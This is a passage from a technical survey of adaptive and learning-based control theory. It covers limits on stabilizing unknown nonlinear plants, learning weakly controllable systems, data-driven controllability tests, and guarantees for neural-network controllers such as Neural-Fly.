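This limit exists only because of noise. Without it, the controller could compute a exactly from a single transition out of a nonzero state and cancel a yᵇ for any b. Guo points out that the loop can blow up even though the estimates of a converge to the true value. The state grows so fast that the remaining error has a larger effect at each step, even as the error itself shrinks.

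In September 2026 Liu determined what happens when b is unknown too. The limit drops from 4 to 3√3/2, or about 2.598. One observation can't separate the two unknowns. For example, 2y² and 0.2y³ both equal 200 at y = 10, but at y = 1,000 they differ by a factor of 100. The controller needs observations at two different sizes, and the smaller one, which is less accurate, determines the error. The recurrence therefore reaches one step further back:

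ℓ(n+1) = b(ℓ(n) − ℓ(n−2))

Constant growth now requires b = z³/(z² − 1), which is smallest at z = √3. The table compares worst cases and gives the size of each state as a power of ten.

| Plant | Successive sizes (powers of ten) |
|---|---|
| b = 3, exponent known | 1, 3, 6, 9, 9, then back to 0 |
| b = 4.5, exponent known | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 |
| b = 3, exponent unknown | 1, 3, 6, 15, 36 |

If the exponent could be anything between 3 and 3.01, and the coefficient also lies in an interval, no feedback law stabilizes every possible plant. But if the designer knows that the exponent is either exactly 3 or exactly 3.01, the limit returns to 4 and the plant can be stabilized. At a large enough state, the two exponents give transitions that differ by more than any permitted disturbance could explain, so one observation rules out the wrong exponent and leaves only the coefficient unknown. With a continuous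 range, some exponents are always too close together to tell apart at the current state size but far enough apart to matter at the next.

The state may have to be enormous before the exponents can be told apart. If the coefficient lies between 1 and 2, Liu's condition for separating 3 from 3.01 requires y^0.01 to exceed 2, which means a state of more than 10³⁰. For exponents of 3 and 3.5, a state somewhat larger than 4 is enough if the disturbances are small. A designer also cannot obtain the higher limit by rounding the plant's exponent to one on the list, because the proof for a list containing 3 and 3.01 does not cover a plant with exponent 3.005.

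Adding more unknown coefficients lowers the limit further. Guo gives an impossibility condition for a sum of p known powers of y, each with an unknown coefficient. If the powers are nearly equal, the condition rules out stabilization above an exponent of about 2.6 for two coefficients, 1.4 for ten and 1.06 for a hundred. In general, feedback therefore cannot stabilize a system whose unknown function has no known form and may grow faster than linearly, which is why Xie and Guo considered only functions of bounded slope.

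### What the limits apply to

These theorems concern a single law that must work for a whole class of plants, so they do not show that any particular plant is uncontrollable. A designer who knew f could apply u = −f(y) and hold the state within the size of the disturbance, however steep f was. If a theorem proves that no such law exists for the class, the designer has to learn more before the run starts or narrow the class.

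The plants are also unusually easy to control because the controller measures the whole state, knows exactly what its input does and can act on every variable directly. The positive results are therefore optimistic, but the impossibility results, as Guo notes, still apply to any wider class that contains these plants.

In all of these theorems, f also stays fixed during the run. If f changes, old observations become less useful and the limits can tighten. Guo adds that the parts of social, economic and biological systems may pursue their own objectives, and that such systems may fall outside the traditional framework of control theory.

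### Sampling faster

Discrete time is a more serious restriction, because it rules out the very high gains that can overcome an unknown f in continuous time.

Guo reports results for a continuous-time plant whose controller measures the state and updates the input only at regular intervals. The plant is dx/dt = f(x) + u, where f is unknown but |f(x)| is at most L|x| + c, and h is the time between measurements. A stabilizing law exists if Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, and none exists if Lh is above 7.53. Ren and Guo (2005) lowered the 7.53 bound to about 4.757.

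For a reactor with L = 3 per hour, measuring at least every 27 minutes is enough, even if the engineer knows nothing else about f. Measuring less often than every 95 minutes makes a guarantee impossible. These results do not settle the intervals in between. The engineer can handle any slope by sampling fast enough, as long as the sensors and actuators can keep up. If they can't, the neglected dynamics that destabilized the Rohrs example become a problem again.

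Liu's own application shows that an impossibility result can depend on the choice of discrete time. A body moves through a fluid damper whose resisting force is proportional to an unknown power of the speed. Liu approximates the motion in discrete steps and concludes that no control law stabilizes every plant near a given one if that power is 3√3/2 or more. But a damper always opposes motion, so the real body would slow down without any controller. The impossibility arises because the approximation holds the force constant during each step, which at high speed is enough to throw the simulated body backwards faster than it was moving.

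### Staying in a restricted region

These limits all concern states that can grow forever, whereas real quantities are usually bounded. A function that jumps between minus a million and plus a million has a generalized Lipschitz norm of zero, because its values never leave that range. Keeping the state bounded is then trivial, but the recurrence still describes how fast the state can grow within its bounds. If the slope is 3 up to some physical limit, then in the worst case the state can cover more than 1,000 times the size of its first step within ten steps, and can reach that limit.

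Liu's escaping runs start at sufficiently large states, so the theorem does not rule out a control law that works when the starting deviations and disturbances are small.

If something else keeps the state inside a known region, the controller can learn f there whatever its slope. Suppose each variable has a range of 10 units, and one observation is accurate enough to use throughout a cell 0.1 units wide. With one variable there are 100 cells, so the controller can enter a cell it hasn't observed at most 100 times. With three variables there are a million cells, and with 100 variables there are 10²⁰⁰, so the controller could never observe them all. A restricted region therefore removes the theoretical limit for any number of variables, but without further structure it helps in practice only when there are few.

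Xie and Guo raise a further difficulty for controllers that approximate f with a neural network or a similar model. The approximation is accurate only on a bounded region, so the designer has to prove that the state stays there before relying on the model. Positive results for neural models need extra assumptions to avoid circular reasoning.

### Known structure and agnostic control

Knowing the form of f often helps more than knowing its size. If f(y) = a y, an observation at one state reveals f at every other state, so the self-tuning regulators described earlier can handle any value of a. But no controller can handle a function with a slope of 3 if its form is unknown. High dimension is not an obstacle either when the structure is known. A linear plant with 1,000 variables has a million unknown coefficients, but without noise, 1,000 transitions from linearly independent states determine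 them all.

Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*, study how well a controller can do in this situation when it has no time to waste. Their example is a pilot trying to land an aircraft that has just lost a wing. The plant is a particle on a line,

dq = (a q + u) dt + dW

where q is its position and W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random noise. The cost is the total of q² + u² up to a fixed time T. The coefficient a may be any real number, and the controller has no prior belief about it, which is why they call the problem agnostic.

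The goal is to minimize a strategy's worst-case regret, across all values of a, over the fixed period. For each a, regret is the strategy's expected cost divided by the lowest expected cost for a controller that knows a, with a small constant added to the denominator so that negligible costs don't dominate the comparison. Many adaptive control results instead describe regret only after a long time.

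If a lies in a known interval, the optimal strategy is to act as though a could take only finitely many values, each with a certain probability. The strategy's regret is largest at exactly these values. If a can be any real number, Carruth and colleagues construct strategies whose worst-case regret comes as close as desired to the minimum.

When a lies outside a sufficiently large interval, their strategy does almost as well as one that knows a from the start. An extreme value of a produces motion that is easy to distinguish from the noise, and the controller can respond almost at once because it observes continuously. In Xie and Guo's class, by contrast, a steeper f makes each observation less useful for predicting f elsewhere.

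The result assumes that a certain partial differential equation has a sufficiently smooth solution. Numerical simulations support this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The result also covers only expected cost over a fixed period in one dimension, and does not guarantee that the particle stays bounded forever.

The controller in this problem also knows how its input affects the system. Carruth and colleagues describe a harder problem in which it does not: dq = a u dt + dW, where a is 1 or −1 with equal probability. They conjecture that no strategy is optimal here, because in some situations a larger burst of input would always reveal sooner whether a is 1 or −1.

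## Can a learner find out whether it can control the system?

In many real plants, unlike most of those in the previous section, a controller can influence some variables only through others. It may not know how strong the connection is or whether there is one. The rank test determines whether the system is controllable when A and B are known exactly, but a learner has only estimates, and a tiny error in them can change the result.

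### Distance to uncontrollability

Almost every pair of matrices passes the rank test. A pair fails only if its entries satisfy an exact equation, so adding a small random number to each entry of an uncontrollable pair almost certainly makes it controllable. For the same reason, a model estimated from noisy data will nearly always pass, even if the plant is uncontrollable.

In 1981 Paige proposed a more informative measure, the **distance to uncontrollability**, which is the size of the smallest change to A and B that makes the pair uncontrollable. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) credits Eising with the first proof, in 1984, of a formula for it:

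distance = minimum over complex z of σ_min([A − zI, B])

Here σ_min is the smallest singular value, which measures how far a matrix is from losing rank. A pair is uncontrollable exactly when [A − zI, B] loses rank for some z, so the formula minimizes σ_min over z. This minimization is not convex. According to *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019), Gu developed the first practical algorithm for it in 2000.

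Consider the plant

x₁(t+1) = 1.1 x₁(t) + ε x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = u(t)

The input sets x₂ directly but affects x₁ only through the coupling ε. Without control, x₁ grows by 10 per cent per step. If ε = 0, no controller can stabilize the plant. If ε = 0.001, the plant passes the rank test, but cancelling a deviation of x₁ = 1 in one step requires x₂ = −1,100. If the actuator can only move x₂ between −1 and 1, it can bring x₁ back only while x₁ is within 0.01 of zero.

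Eising's formula gives a distance of about 0.0007 for this plant, which is less than ε itself. The nearest uncontrollable plant keeps about half of the coupling and changes the first equation to

x₁(t+1) = 1.1 x₁(t) + 0.00055 x₂(t) − 0.0005 u(t)

Each input now pushes x₁ directly, and one step later its effect through x₂ exactly cancels the direct effect. The combination x₁ + 0.0005 x₂ grows by 10 per cent per step whatever the controller does.

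A plant can be close to an uncontrollable one but far from any that cannot be stabilized. If the factor 1.1 were 0.5, the plant would still be within 0.001 of an uncontrollable one, but x₁ would decay without control. Making the plant unstabilizable would also require raising the 0.5 to 1, so the nearest unstabilizable plant is about 0.5 away. Eising's formula gives this distance if z is restricted to numbers of magnitude 1 or more.

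### Learning a weak coupling

Suppose the controller knows everything about the plant except ε, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 acts on x₁. If x₂ stays near 1, each step gives one measurement of ε with a typical error of 0.01, and averaging N measurements reduces the standard error to 0.01/√N. After 100 steps the standard error is 0.001, as large as ε, and the estimate still has about a one in six chance of having the wrong sign. By then x₁ has grown about 14,000-fold. If x₁ started at 1, cancelling it now requires an x₂ of about −15 million. Halving the standard error would take another 300 steps.

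A controller that used larger inputs would learn ε much faster. The standard error shrinks as the sum of the squares of x₂ grows, so a single step with x₂ = 100 determines ε to within about 0.0001 and moves x₁ by only 0.1. The difficulty therefore comes from having a weak coupling, an unstable variable and a limit on the input together. If that limit is 1, even a controller given the exact value of ε would fail, because the noise in a single step can push x₁ past 0.01.

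### When the estimated model cannot be controlled

An adaptive controller that uses certainty equivalence computes its gains from the current estimate. For the example, the law that would bring x₁ to zero in two steps is

u = −(1.21/ε̂) x₁ − 1.1 x₂

where ε̂ is the estimate of ε. Suppose ε̂ starts at −0.001 and the true value is 0.001. If the estimate changes gradually, it has to pass through zero. When it reaches −0.0001, the gain on x₁ is 12,100 and still has the wrong sign. At zero the law is undefined, because the model is uncontrollable. An estimate may also settle at such a point. *Optimal Adaptive Control of Linear Stochastic Systems with Quadratic Cost Function* (2024) points out that when least-squares estimates settle on false values, nothing guarantees that the resulting model is stabilizable.

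Cristi (1987), in *A note on indirect adaptive control with stabilizable plant estimates*, extended two recent schemes for avoiding such models to general estimation procedures. De la Sen, in *Adaptive Stabilization of Continuous-Time Systems Through a Controllable Modified Estimation Model*, moves the estimate away from these models by adjusting its parameters so that a determinant that is zero for uncontrollable models never falls below a fixed size. In the example, ε̂ would jump over a small interval around zero. Alonso-Quesada and De La Sen (2002), in *Adaptive Stabilization for Non-Controllable Time-Varying Plants by Using Multiestimation*, instead run several estimators at once. A supervisor chooses which one the controller uses and keeps it for at least a minimum time.

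A third remedy uses random search. *Adaptive linear quadratic optimal control for discrete-time stochastic systems* (Liu and Zhao, November 2026) applies it to a weighted form of least squares whose estimates always converge, though not necessarily to the true values. The method defines a region of alternative models around each estimate, widest in the directions where the data are least informative. The controller draws a model from this region at random and adopts it only if its score on a measure of stabilizability exceeds the current model's by a fixed factor. As long as the true plant is stabilizable, unstabilizable models are rare in the region, so the search moves away from them. The controller also adds a random probing signal that slowly fades.

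Liu and Zhao prove that this controller eventually achieves the same average cost as the best controller for a known plant, provided the standard equation for that best controller has a stabilizing solution. The estimates only need to become correct for the part of the plant that inputs or noise can affect. The theorem covers the example above for any nonzero ε. But, like the optimality result for self-tuning regulators, it doesn't limit how large x₁ becomes before the controller has learned enough.

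These remedies keep the model controllable, but they do not make the plant controllable. If the true ε were zero, a controller that never allowed ε̂ to be zero would keep pushing x₂ to correct a variable it cannot affect.

### How many samples does it take?

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, derived explicit numbers for a learner that can restart its plant. It runs N short experiments from the zero state with random inputs, fits A and B by least squares, and designs a controller that allows for the error in the fit. For a plant with n state variables and p inputs, the error in A is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

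16 σ_w √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / (λN))

Here σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise, and λ measures how strongly inputs and noise together move the state in the direction that responds least. Noise therefore makes each measurement less precise, but it also moves variables that the inputs barely affect.

With enough experiments, the extra cost of the resulting controller also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Dean and colleagues point out that, in their bound, heavily damped plants are easy to control but hard to estimate, because they barely respond to the inputs, and the reverse is true of unstable plants. Restarting removes much of the danger of unstable plants. In the example above, x₁ grows by only 77 per cent in the six steps before the next restart. A learner that has to control a plant while it runs does not have this protection.

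One test used a simulated plant with three weakly coupled variables, each with its own input and each growing by 1 per cent per step. After 60 experiments of six steps, a controller designed as if the estimates were exact stabilized the true plant in only about 80 of 100 repetitions, and nothing in the design procedure indicated which ones would fail. A robust procedure either produces a controller that stabilizes every plant within the estimates' error bounds or reports that it could not find one. However, the simpler controller often performed better when it worked. When the robust procedure fails, it also does not show whether the reason is too little data, an overcautious design method or a plant that no controller can stabilize.

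Bounds like this one grow only modestly with n, but they contain constants that depend on the plant. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) showed that these constants can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Their hard case extends the example to a longer chain of variables, with the input acting on the last one. The input's effect passes from one variable to the next and is multiplied by μ < 1 at each link. The first variable, which the effect reaches last, does not decay on its own. Two versions of the plant differ only in the sign of the final link. The learner has to find out this sign, because a stabilizing gain on the first variable must be negative for one version and positive for the other.

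To fail with probability at most δ on every plant whose links are at least as strong as μ, any method needs

N σ_u² ≥ ½ (1 − μ)² μ^(−2κ) log(1/(3δ))

where σ_u² limits the average squared input. The number κ, called the controllability index, is how many steps the inputs need before they can move the state in every direction. In the chain it equals the number of variables. With μ = 0.5, σ_u = 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound is about 240 samples for five variables, 250,000 for ten and 260 billion for twenty. As in the example, stronger inputs can replace samples.

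No link in this chain is weaker than μ, but Eising's formula shows that the distance to uncontrollability is at most μⁿ, or about 0.001 for ten variables with μ = 0.5. The required number of samples grows roughly as the inverse square of that distance. The distance is a poorer guide to difficulty for a chain of integrators, in which each variable accumulates the one before it. It shrinks only in proportion to 1/n for such a chain, according to *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021). Yet Tsiamis and colleagues prove that regret can still grow exponentially with the chain's length. This happens because the chain strongly amplifies every input, rather than because its links are weak, so even a small probing signal adds a lot of regret.

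In the hard case used to prove the bound on samples, noise acts only on the first variable. If noise also acted on the others, the learner could observe how their random movements affect the first variable, and nobody has shown that the learner would still need exponentially many samples. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the number of samples needed grows at most exponentially with κ for plants with links of at least a given strength, provided the plant's state does not grow exponentially without control. If there are enough actuators to keep κ to about the logarithm of n, the number of samples grows only polynomially with n.

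### Deciding without identifying the plant

A learner can sometimes determine whether a system has a property, such as controllability, without knowing A and B. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) calls noise-free data informative for a property if every model that fits the data exactly has that property. Let the columns of X₋ be the observed states and the columns of X₊ the states that followed them. The data are informative for controllability exactly when X₊ − λX₋ has rank n for every complex number λ. For stabilizability, this rank condition only has to hold when |λ| ≥ 1.

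Two steps can be enough to show that a plant is controllable. Suppose a plant with two state variables starts at (0, 0), an input of 1 takes it to (1, 0), and an input of 0 then takes it to (0, 1). Two entries of A are still unknown, but the plant is certainly controllable, because scaled versions of these two responses can be added to reach any point in the plane.

A learner can know that a stabilizing controller exists without knowing which one it is. If the reactor starts at its target temperature and an input of 1 raises it by 1 degree, every value of a in x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) fits the data. All of these plants are stabilizable, but no fixed gain stabilizes both a = 1 and a = −1. An adaptive controller would learn a from the next step.

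In other cases the data are enough to find a stabilizing gain but not to identify the plant. One of van Waarde and colleagues' examples is an unstable plant that starts at (1, 0) and, with an input of −1 at each step, moves to (0.5, 1) and then to (−0.25, 1). That gives four equations for six unknown numbers, but the law u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ stabilizes every plant that fits. Both recorded inputs match this law, so the data show how the closed loop moves from two independent states, and linearity determines how it moves from all others. Finding the law with the lowest quadratic cost requires essentially the same data as identifying the plant.

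Some kinds of prior knowledge can reduce the data needed. Shakouri, van Waarde and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability*, prove that knowing a plant is controllable never makes it easier to find a stabilizing gain. That knowledge excludes only isolated models, and a gain that stabilizes all the others stabilizes those too. Knowing that a plant is stabilizable can help. For example, if one variable stayed at zero throughout the record and no input moved it, the data don't show how fast it would grow or decay, but stabilizability implies that it decays.

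When a record fails the controllability test, the engineer may want to know whether more data could help. *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that either none of the models that fit the data is controllable or almost all of them are. If none is, the data have shown that the plant is uncontrollable, and further experiments are pointless. If almost all are, the plant may still be too hard to control in practice. When ε is the only unknown in the earlier example, almost every value of it gives a controllable plant, including values far too small to be useful.

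Willems and colleagues' fundamental lemma, published in 2005, describes how to collect enough data. Each stretch of n + 1 consecutive inputs forms a column of a matrix. If this matrix has full row rank and the plant is controllable, a noise-free record of inputs and states determines A and B. For a plant with one input, this takes at least 2n + 1 steps, or five in the example. The lemma does not apply when ε = 0, because the plant is then uncontrollable. If x₁ also starts at zero, it stays there under any input sequence, and the record does not show that it is unstable.

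### What noise does to these tests

Random noise nearly always gives a data matrix full rank, so rank conditions are almost meaningless for noisy data. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (Coulson, van Waarde and Dörfler, 2022) instead uses the smallest singular value of the data matrix. The error in the estimated model is at most the largest singular value of the noise matrix divided by that smallest singular value. A simulation in the paper used three sequences of 50 inputs that differed only in scale, with the same noise each time. The controllers built from the weaker inputs tracked their target less well, even though all three sequences satisfied the original lemma's rank condition.

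They also calculate how strong the inputs must be to keep that singular value above a chosen level. The required strength is inversely proportional to a measure of the plant's controllability, and the designer needs a lower bound on that measure beforehand. An engineer who suspects that a plant is only weakly controllable must therefore guess how weakly in order to design an experiment that is sure to reveal it.

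Zhang and colleagues show that if the noise can be arbitrarily large, even in a single known direction, no record can prove that every model that fits is controllable. In the example, noise could account for every movement of x₁, so ε = 0 always fits. A statistical conclusion, such as 99 per cent confidence that ε is positive, is still possible. The result does not apply when the noise has a known limit. *Data-driven control of continuous-time systems* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, in that case, for the data to determine a gain that stabilizes every plant that fits, with a single quadratic Lyapunov function for all of them.

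Suppose the noise on x₁ never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude. A single step with x₂ = 100 then moves x₁ by 0.09 to 0.11 more than its own growth would, which proves that the coupling exists and is positive. If x₂ has to stay at 1, the coupling adds only 0.001 per step, and in the worst case the noise can mask it no matter how long the record is.

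## What can be proved when the model is a neural network?

Most of the proofs so far assume that the designer can write down the form of the plant's equations. Nobody can do this for a drone in gusty wind, so engineers use a neural network in place of the missing terms and adjust its weights during flight. This approach relies on theorems showing that a large enough network can represent almost any function, but those theorems depend on a condition that causes trouble once the network is part of a feedback loop, so unmodelled dynamics remain a concern.

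### Accurate only inside a region

According to the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can match a continuous function as closely as desired on a compact set, that is, a closed and bounded region. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) points out that the theorem is valid only on such sets. Take the plant dx/dt = x³ + u, and suppose a network N stays within 1 of x³ as long as x is between −3 and 3. N consists of bell-shaped units centred in this range, so its output fades to zero outside. The controller applies

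u = −N(x) − 4x

Inside the range, the closed loop follows dx/dt = −4x plus an error of at most 1. At x = 3 the state moves back toward the target at a rate of at least 11, so it can't leave the range, and it settles within 0.25 of the target. At x = 4 the network outputs almost nothing, so a state starting there moves outward at a rate of 64 − 16 = 48 and becomes infinite in less than 0.04 time units. Adding more units in the same range would make N more accurate there but wouldn't change how the system behaves outside it.

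A learner has a harder problem, because its network starts out inaccurate. If N outputs zero at first and x starts at 2.5, the state moves outward at a rate of 5.6 and may leave the range before the network has learned anything. The proof can assume an accurate network only while the state stays in the range, but it must use that accuracy to show that the state stays there. Sun and Zou (2025), in *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation*, describe this as a dilemma in many published works, which prove that the state is bounded by assuming that it is bounded. They add that most results do not give the size of the range. If the range expands as the state moves, adding neurons does not necessarily reduce the error.

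Sometimes the region is simply assumed. In *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) add an L1 adaptive controller to a motion model learned from human demonstrations and test it on handwriting datasets. They assume that trajectories never leave a compact region containing a tube around the planned path. This is reasonable for a robot arm with limited reach, but harder to justify for a quantity with no physical limit.

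The difficulty also disappears when the run has a fixed length. *Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2026) proves that if the inputs are bounded, a neural model can follow the true system as closely as desired up to any fixed time, because the states reachable by then lie in a bounded region. But the error bound grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the result does not establish stability.

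### Ways out of the circle

One way to complete the proof is to start well inside the region where the network is accurate and show that the state never reaches the edge. *Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory* (2023) gives an example. If the network is accurate for states up to size 3 and the reference model never exceeds 1, the state stays in the region as long as the tracking error is below 2. The proof starts with an error below 2 and uses a Lyapunov function V to show that it stays there. The initial error has to leave some margin because V also includes the error in the weights, so the tracking error can grow while V falls, as it did in the earlier reactor run when the deviation rose from 4 to 5 degrees.

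Strong feedback can enforce the same thing. Suppose projection keeps the magnitude of N's output below 28. A feedback gain of 19 then holds the cubic plant within 3, whatever the weights are. At the edge, the plant and the network together push outward at no more than 55, while the feedback pulls back at 57. Here the ordinary feedback provides the stability, and the network only reduces the remaining error. The gain may also be too high for a plant with neglected fast dynamics.

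With Gaussian noise, the state will eventually exceed any fixed limit, whatever the feedback gain, because the noise is unbounded. The reactor loop x(t+1) = 0.3 x(t) + w(t+1), with noise of variance 1, is more than 5.2 degrees off target about once in 1.4 million steps. A proof that depends on the state staying in a bounded region can therefore give only a probability that it stays there for a limited time.

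Sun and Zou avoid the region by giving the network the desired state as input instead of the actual state. The designer chooses the desired state and so knows its range beforehand. The network learns the plant's behaviour along the desired path, and a separate feedback term counters the difference between the behaviour there and at the actual state. The theorem then holds from any bounded starting state, but the designer has to know a function that limits this difference. If the target for the cubic plant is zero, the network only has to learn that 0³ = 0, and the feedback term has to counter all of x³. The guarantee therefore depends mostly on prior knowledge of how fast the plant's dynamics can grow.

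A designer can also keep the network out of the part of the control loop that needs the proof. Annaswamy and colleagues did this with the learned policy in their quadrotor design, and their stability theorem concerns the adaptive inner loop. They noted in 2021 that reinforcement learning with general deep networks had no guarantee of reaching an optimal policy.

### Least squares with a network

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, by Haizheng Li, takes a different approach and extends the self-tuning regulator to models that include deep networks. The plant is

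y(t+1) = f(θ\*, Y(t), U(t)) + w(t+1)

where Y holds the last few outputs, U holds the current input and the last few, and θ\* is a list of d true parameters, such as a network's weights and biases. At each step the regulator looks for the parameters with the smallest total squared prediction error over the whole record, to within a fixed tolerance. It then applies the input for which that model predicts the desired output, which is certainty equivalence again.

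The theorem assumes that the true parameters lie in a known compact set. Any two models in the set may differ by at most a constant times 1 + |Y| + |U|, and the difference must shrink as their parameters approach each other. If the difference grew faster with |Y| and |U|, the limits on what any feedback can handle would apply. Multilayer networks with bounded weights and the usual activation functions, including ReLU and tanh, satisfy both conditions.

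Invertibility is harder to guarantee. It requires that, for every model the regulator might choose, some input produces the desired prediction, and that the size of this input grows at most linearly with recent signals. A network that ends in a tanh unit can't predict an output of 2, because its predictions stay between -1 and 1. The designer can avoid this problem by adding the input outside the network, as in y(t+1) = g(θ, Y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1), where g is the network, but this requires knowing how the input affects the output. The plant must also be minimum phase, so that holding the output on target doesn't require ever larger inputs.

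Under these assumptions, Haizheng Li proves that the average squared input and output stay bounded and that the average squared tracking error converges to the noise variance, the lowest any controller can achieve. The largest output so far may keep growing, though more slowly than the square root of time. The theorem therefore allows Gaussian noise and doesn't need a bounded region.

The proof doesn't need excitation either. It divides the parameter set into small cells, so that networks in the same cell make nearly the same predictions. When the regulator uses a network from some cell and predicts badly, the error adds to the misfit of every network in that cell. Least squares can select a network from the cell again only while this accumulated misfit stays small, so each cell can cause only a limited amount of error, and the number of cells is finite. The weights don't have to converge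 to their true values, which no data could determine, because doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's function unchanged.

The cells are also why the theorem does not contradict the earlier impossibility results. If the designer knows only that a function's slope is at most 3, every controller fails on some plant in the class. The theorem still covers a network with a slope of 50, because a fixed number of bounded weights can produce unexpected behavior only a limited number of times.

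### Perfect fits that double the state

Haizheng Li gives an example of what happens without the compact set:

y(t+1) = u(t) − 2 y(t) b(y(t) − θ)

The function b is a triangular bump that equals 1 at zero and vanishes beyond a distance of 1/4. The true θ is 0, there is no noise, the target is zero and the state starts at 1. The learner guesses that θ = 1, which puts the bump at the current state. Its model predicts a next state of u − 2, so it applies u = 2. The real bump is at zero and has no effect at 1, so the state becomes 2. The learner then guesses that θ = 2 and applies u = 4, and the state becomes 4.

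The estimated bump and the real one are both far from every earlier state, so the two models give the same values at those states. Each new estimate is therefore an exact least-squares solution, yet the state doubles forever. The estimate θ = 0 would have fitted the data equally well and brought the state to zero in one step.

If the designer knows that θ lies between −10 and 10, the state reaches 16, where the bump can't follow. Every permitted model is then correct at that state, and the regulator brings the state to zero. With limits of plus and minus a million, the state first climbs to 1,048,576. The compact set guarantees that the escape ends, but how far the state gets depends on the set's size. A penalty that grows with time, applied to estimates outside the set, can replace the hard limit.

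### What the bounds imply for large networks

No network matches a real plant exactly, but the theorem still holds with an unmodelled term of up to δ(1 + |Y| + |U|) if δ is below a threshold. The bound on the excess tracking error then has a part that fades as the regulator learns and a lasting part proportional to δ^(4/(d+2)). If the noise rarely takes extreme values, as with Gaussian noise, the bound on the fading part of the prediction error shrinks like T^(−2/(d+2)) after T steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The threshold is at most M^(−(d+2)/4), where M combines several constants of the plant and the model. The last column of the table uses M = 10 as an illustration.

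| Parameters d | Lasting factor for δ = 0.01 | Longer run needed to halve the fading part | Largest δ allowed if M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 2.8 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 64 times | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | over 10¹⁵⁰ times | under 10⁻²⁵⁰ |

With ten parameters and M = 10, a mismatch of 0.01 is too large for the theorem to apply. With a thousand parameters, a very small network by current standards, the bounds are of no practical use. Both problems arise because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Splitting each parameter's range into ten intervals gives ten cells for one parameter, ten billion for ten and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand.

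Haizheng Li constructs closed loops in which the regulator's prediction errors shrink no faster than the theorem's rate, so no proof can establish a faster rate for the whole class of models. The models in these examples are contrived, with small separate bumps for different regions of the parameter set, so an observation about one region reveals little about the others. An ordinary network may learn far more from each observation, but nobody has used that to prove a better theorem for this regulator.

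A larger network can reduce δ, but it can also lower the threshold if the extra depth or width increases the Lipschitz constants on which M depends. For example, ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of 2 can together stretch them by a factor of 1,024. Whether a larger network helps depends on which effect is stronger, and Haizheng Li leaves that calculation to future work.

The problem of the bounded region also arises here. The mismatch has to stay below δ(1 + |Y| + |U|) wherever the state goes, but approximation theorems guarantee a small error only on a compact set. Verifying the bound therefore requires knowing how the plant behaves far outside the range of the data, or at least that it differs from the network there by a small fraction of the state.

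The regulator is also hard to compute, because it needs a nearly global minimum of the squared error at every step, and ordinary training of a network doesn't guarantee one. The tolerance applies to the total error, not the average, so after a million steps with noise of variance 1, a tolerance of 10 means finding the minimum to within one part in 100,000. A search over a fine grid of parameters would succeed, but the grid has the same problem as the cells. Haizheng Li lists efficient computation, parameters that change over time and limits on the input as open problems.

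### Neural-Fly: adapting the last layer

Engineers have flown drones with neural models by adapting only a small part of the network. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) wrote the unknown aerodynamic force as φa, where φ is the output of a deep network that takes in the drone's motion and a is a list of 12 coefficients that depend on the wind. They trained the network beforehand on 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. They also trained a second network to identify the wind from φ, and penalized the first network whenever the second succeeded. This pushed the information about the wind into the coefficients.

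The network stays fixed in flight, and the controller updates only *a*. The force is linear in *a*, so the unknown terms cancel in a Lyapunov function much as they did for the reactor. The update combines the tracking error, the error in predicting the force, and a leakage term that removes the need for persistent excitation.

O'Connell and colleagues flew figure-eights 2.5 metres wide in a wind tunnel. The controllers they compared included a conventional nonlinear controller with an integral term, an L1 controller, and incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which estimates the disturbing force directly. The table gives root-mean-square position errors in centimetres.

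| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear | 11.9 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
| L1 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 13.0 |
| INDI | 7.3 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Neural-Fly's update without the network | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Network trained on another drone | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| Network trained on this drone | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

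The fourth and sixth rows use the same update and differ only in the network, so the network accounts for a drop of between a quarter and two fifths. The network's lead over the best controller without one was 30 per cent in still air and about 12 per cent in the strongest wind, which was twice as fast as any in training. The lead was about 32 per cent in the varying wind, which was also outside the training range. Outdoors, in a breeze of up to 17 km/h, the average error was 7.5 centimetres.

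O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error converges exponentially to a ball around the desired path. The ball's size depends on the measurement noise, how fast the wind changes, the leakage, and d(t), the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce. The theorem covers the adaptation of the coefficients a but takes d(t) as given. It does not bound d(t) at twice the training wind speed, so the good results there are supported only by experiment.

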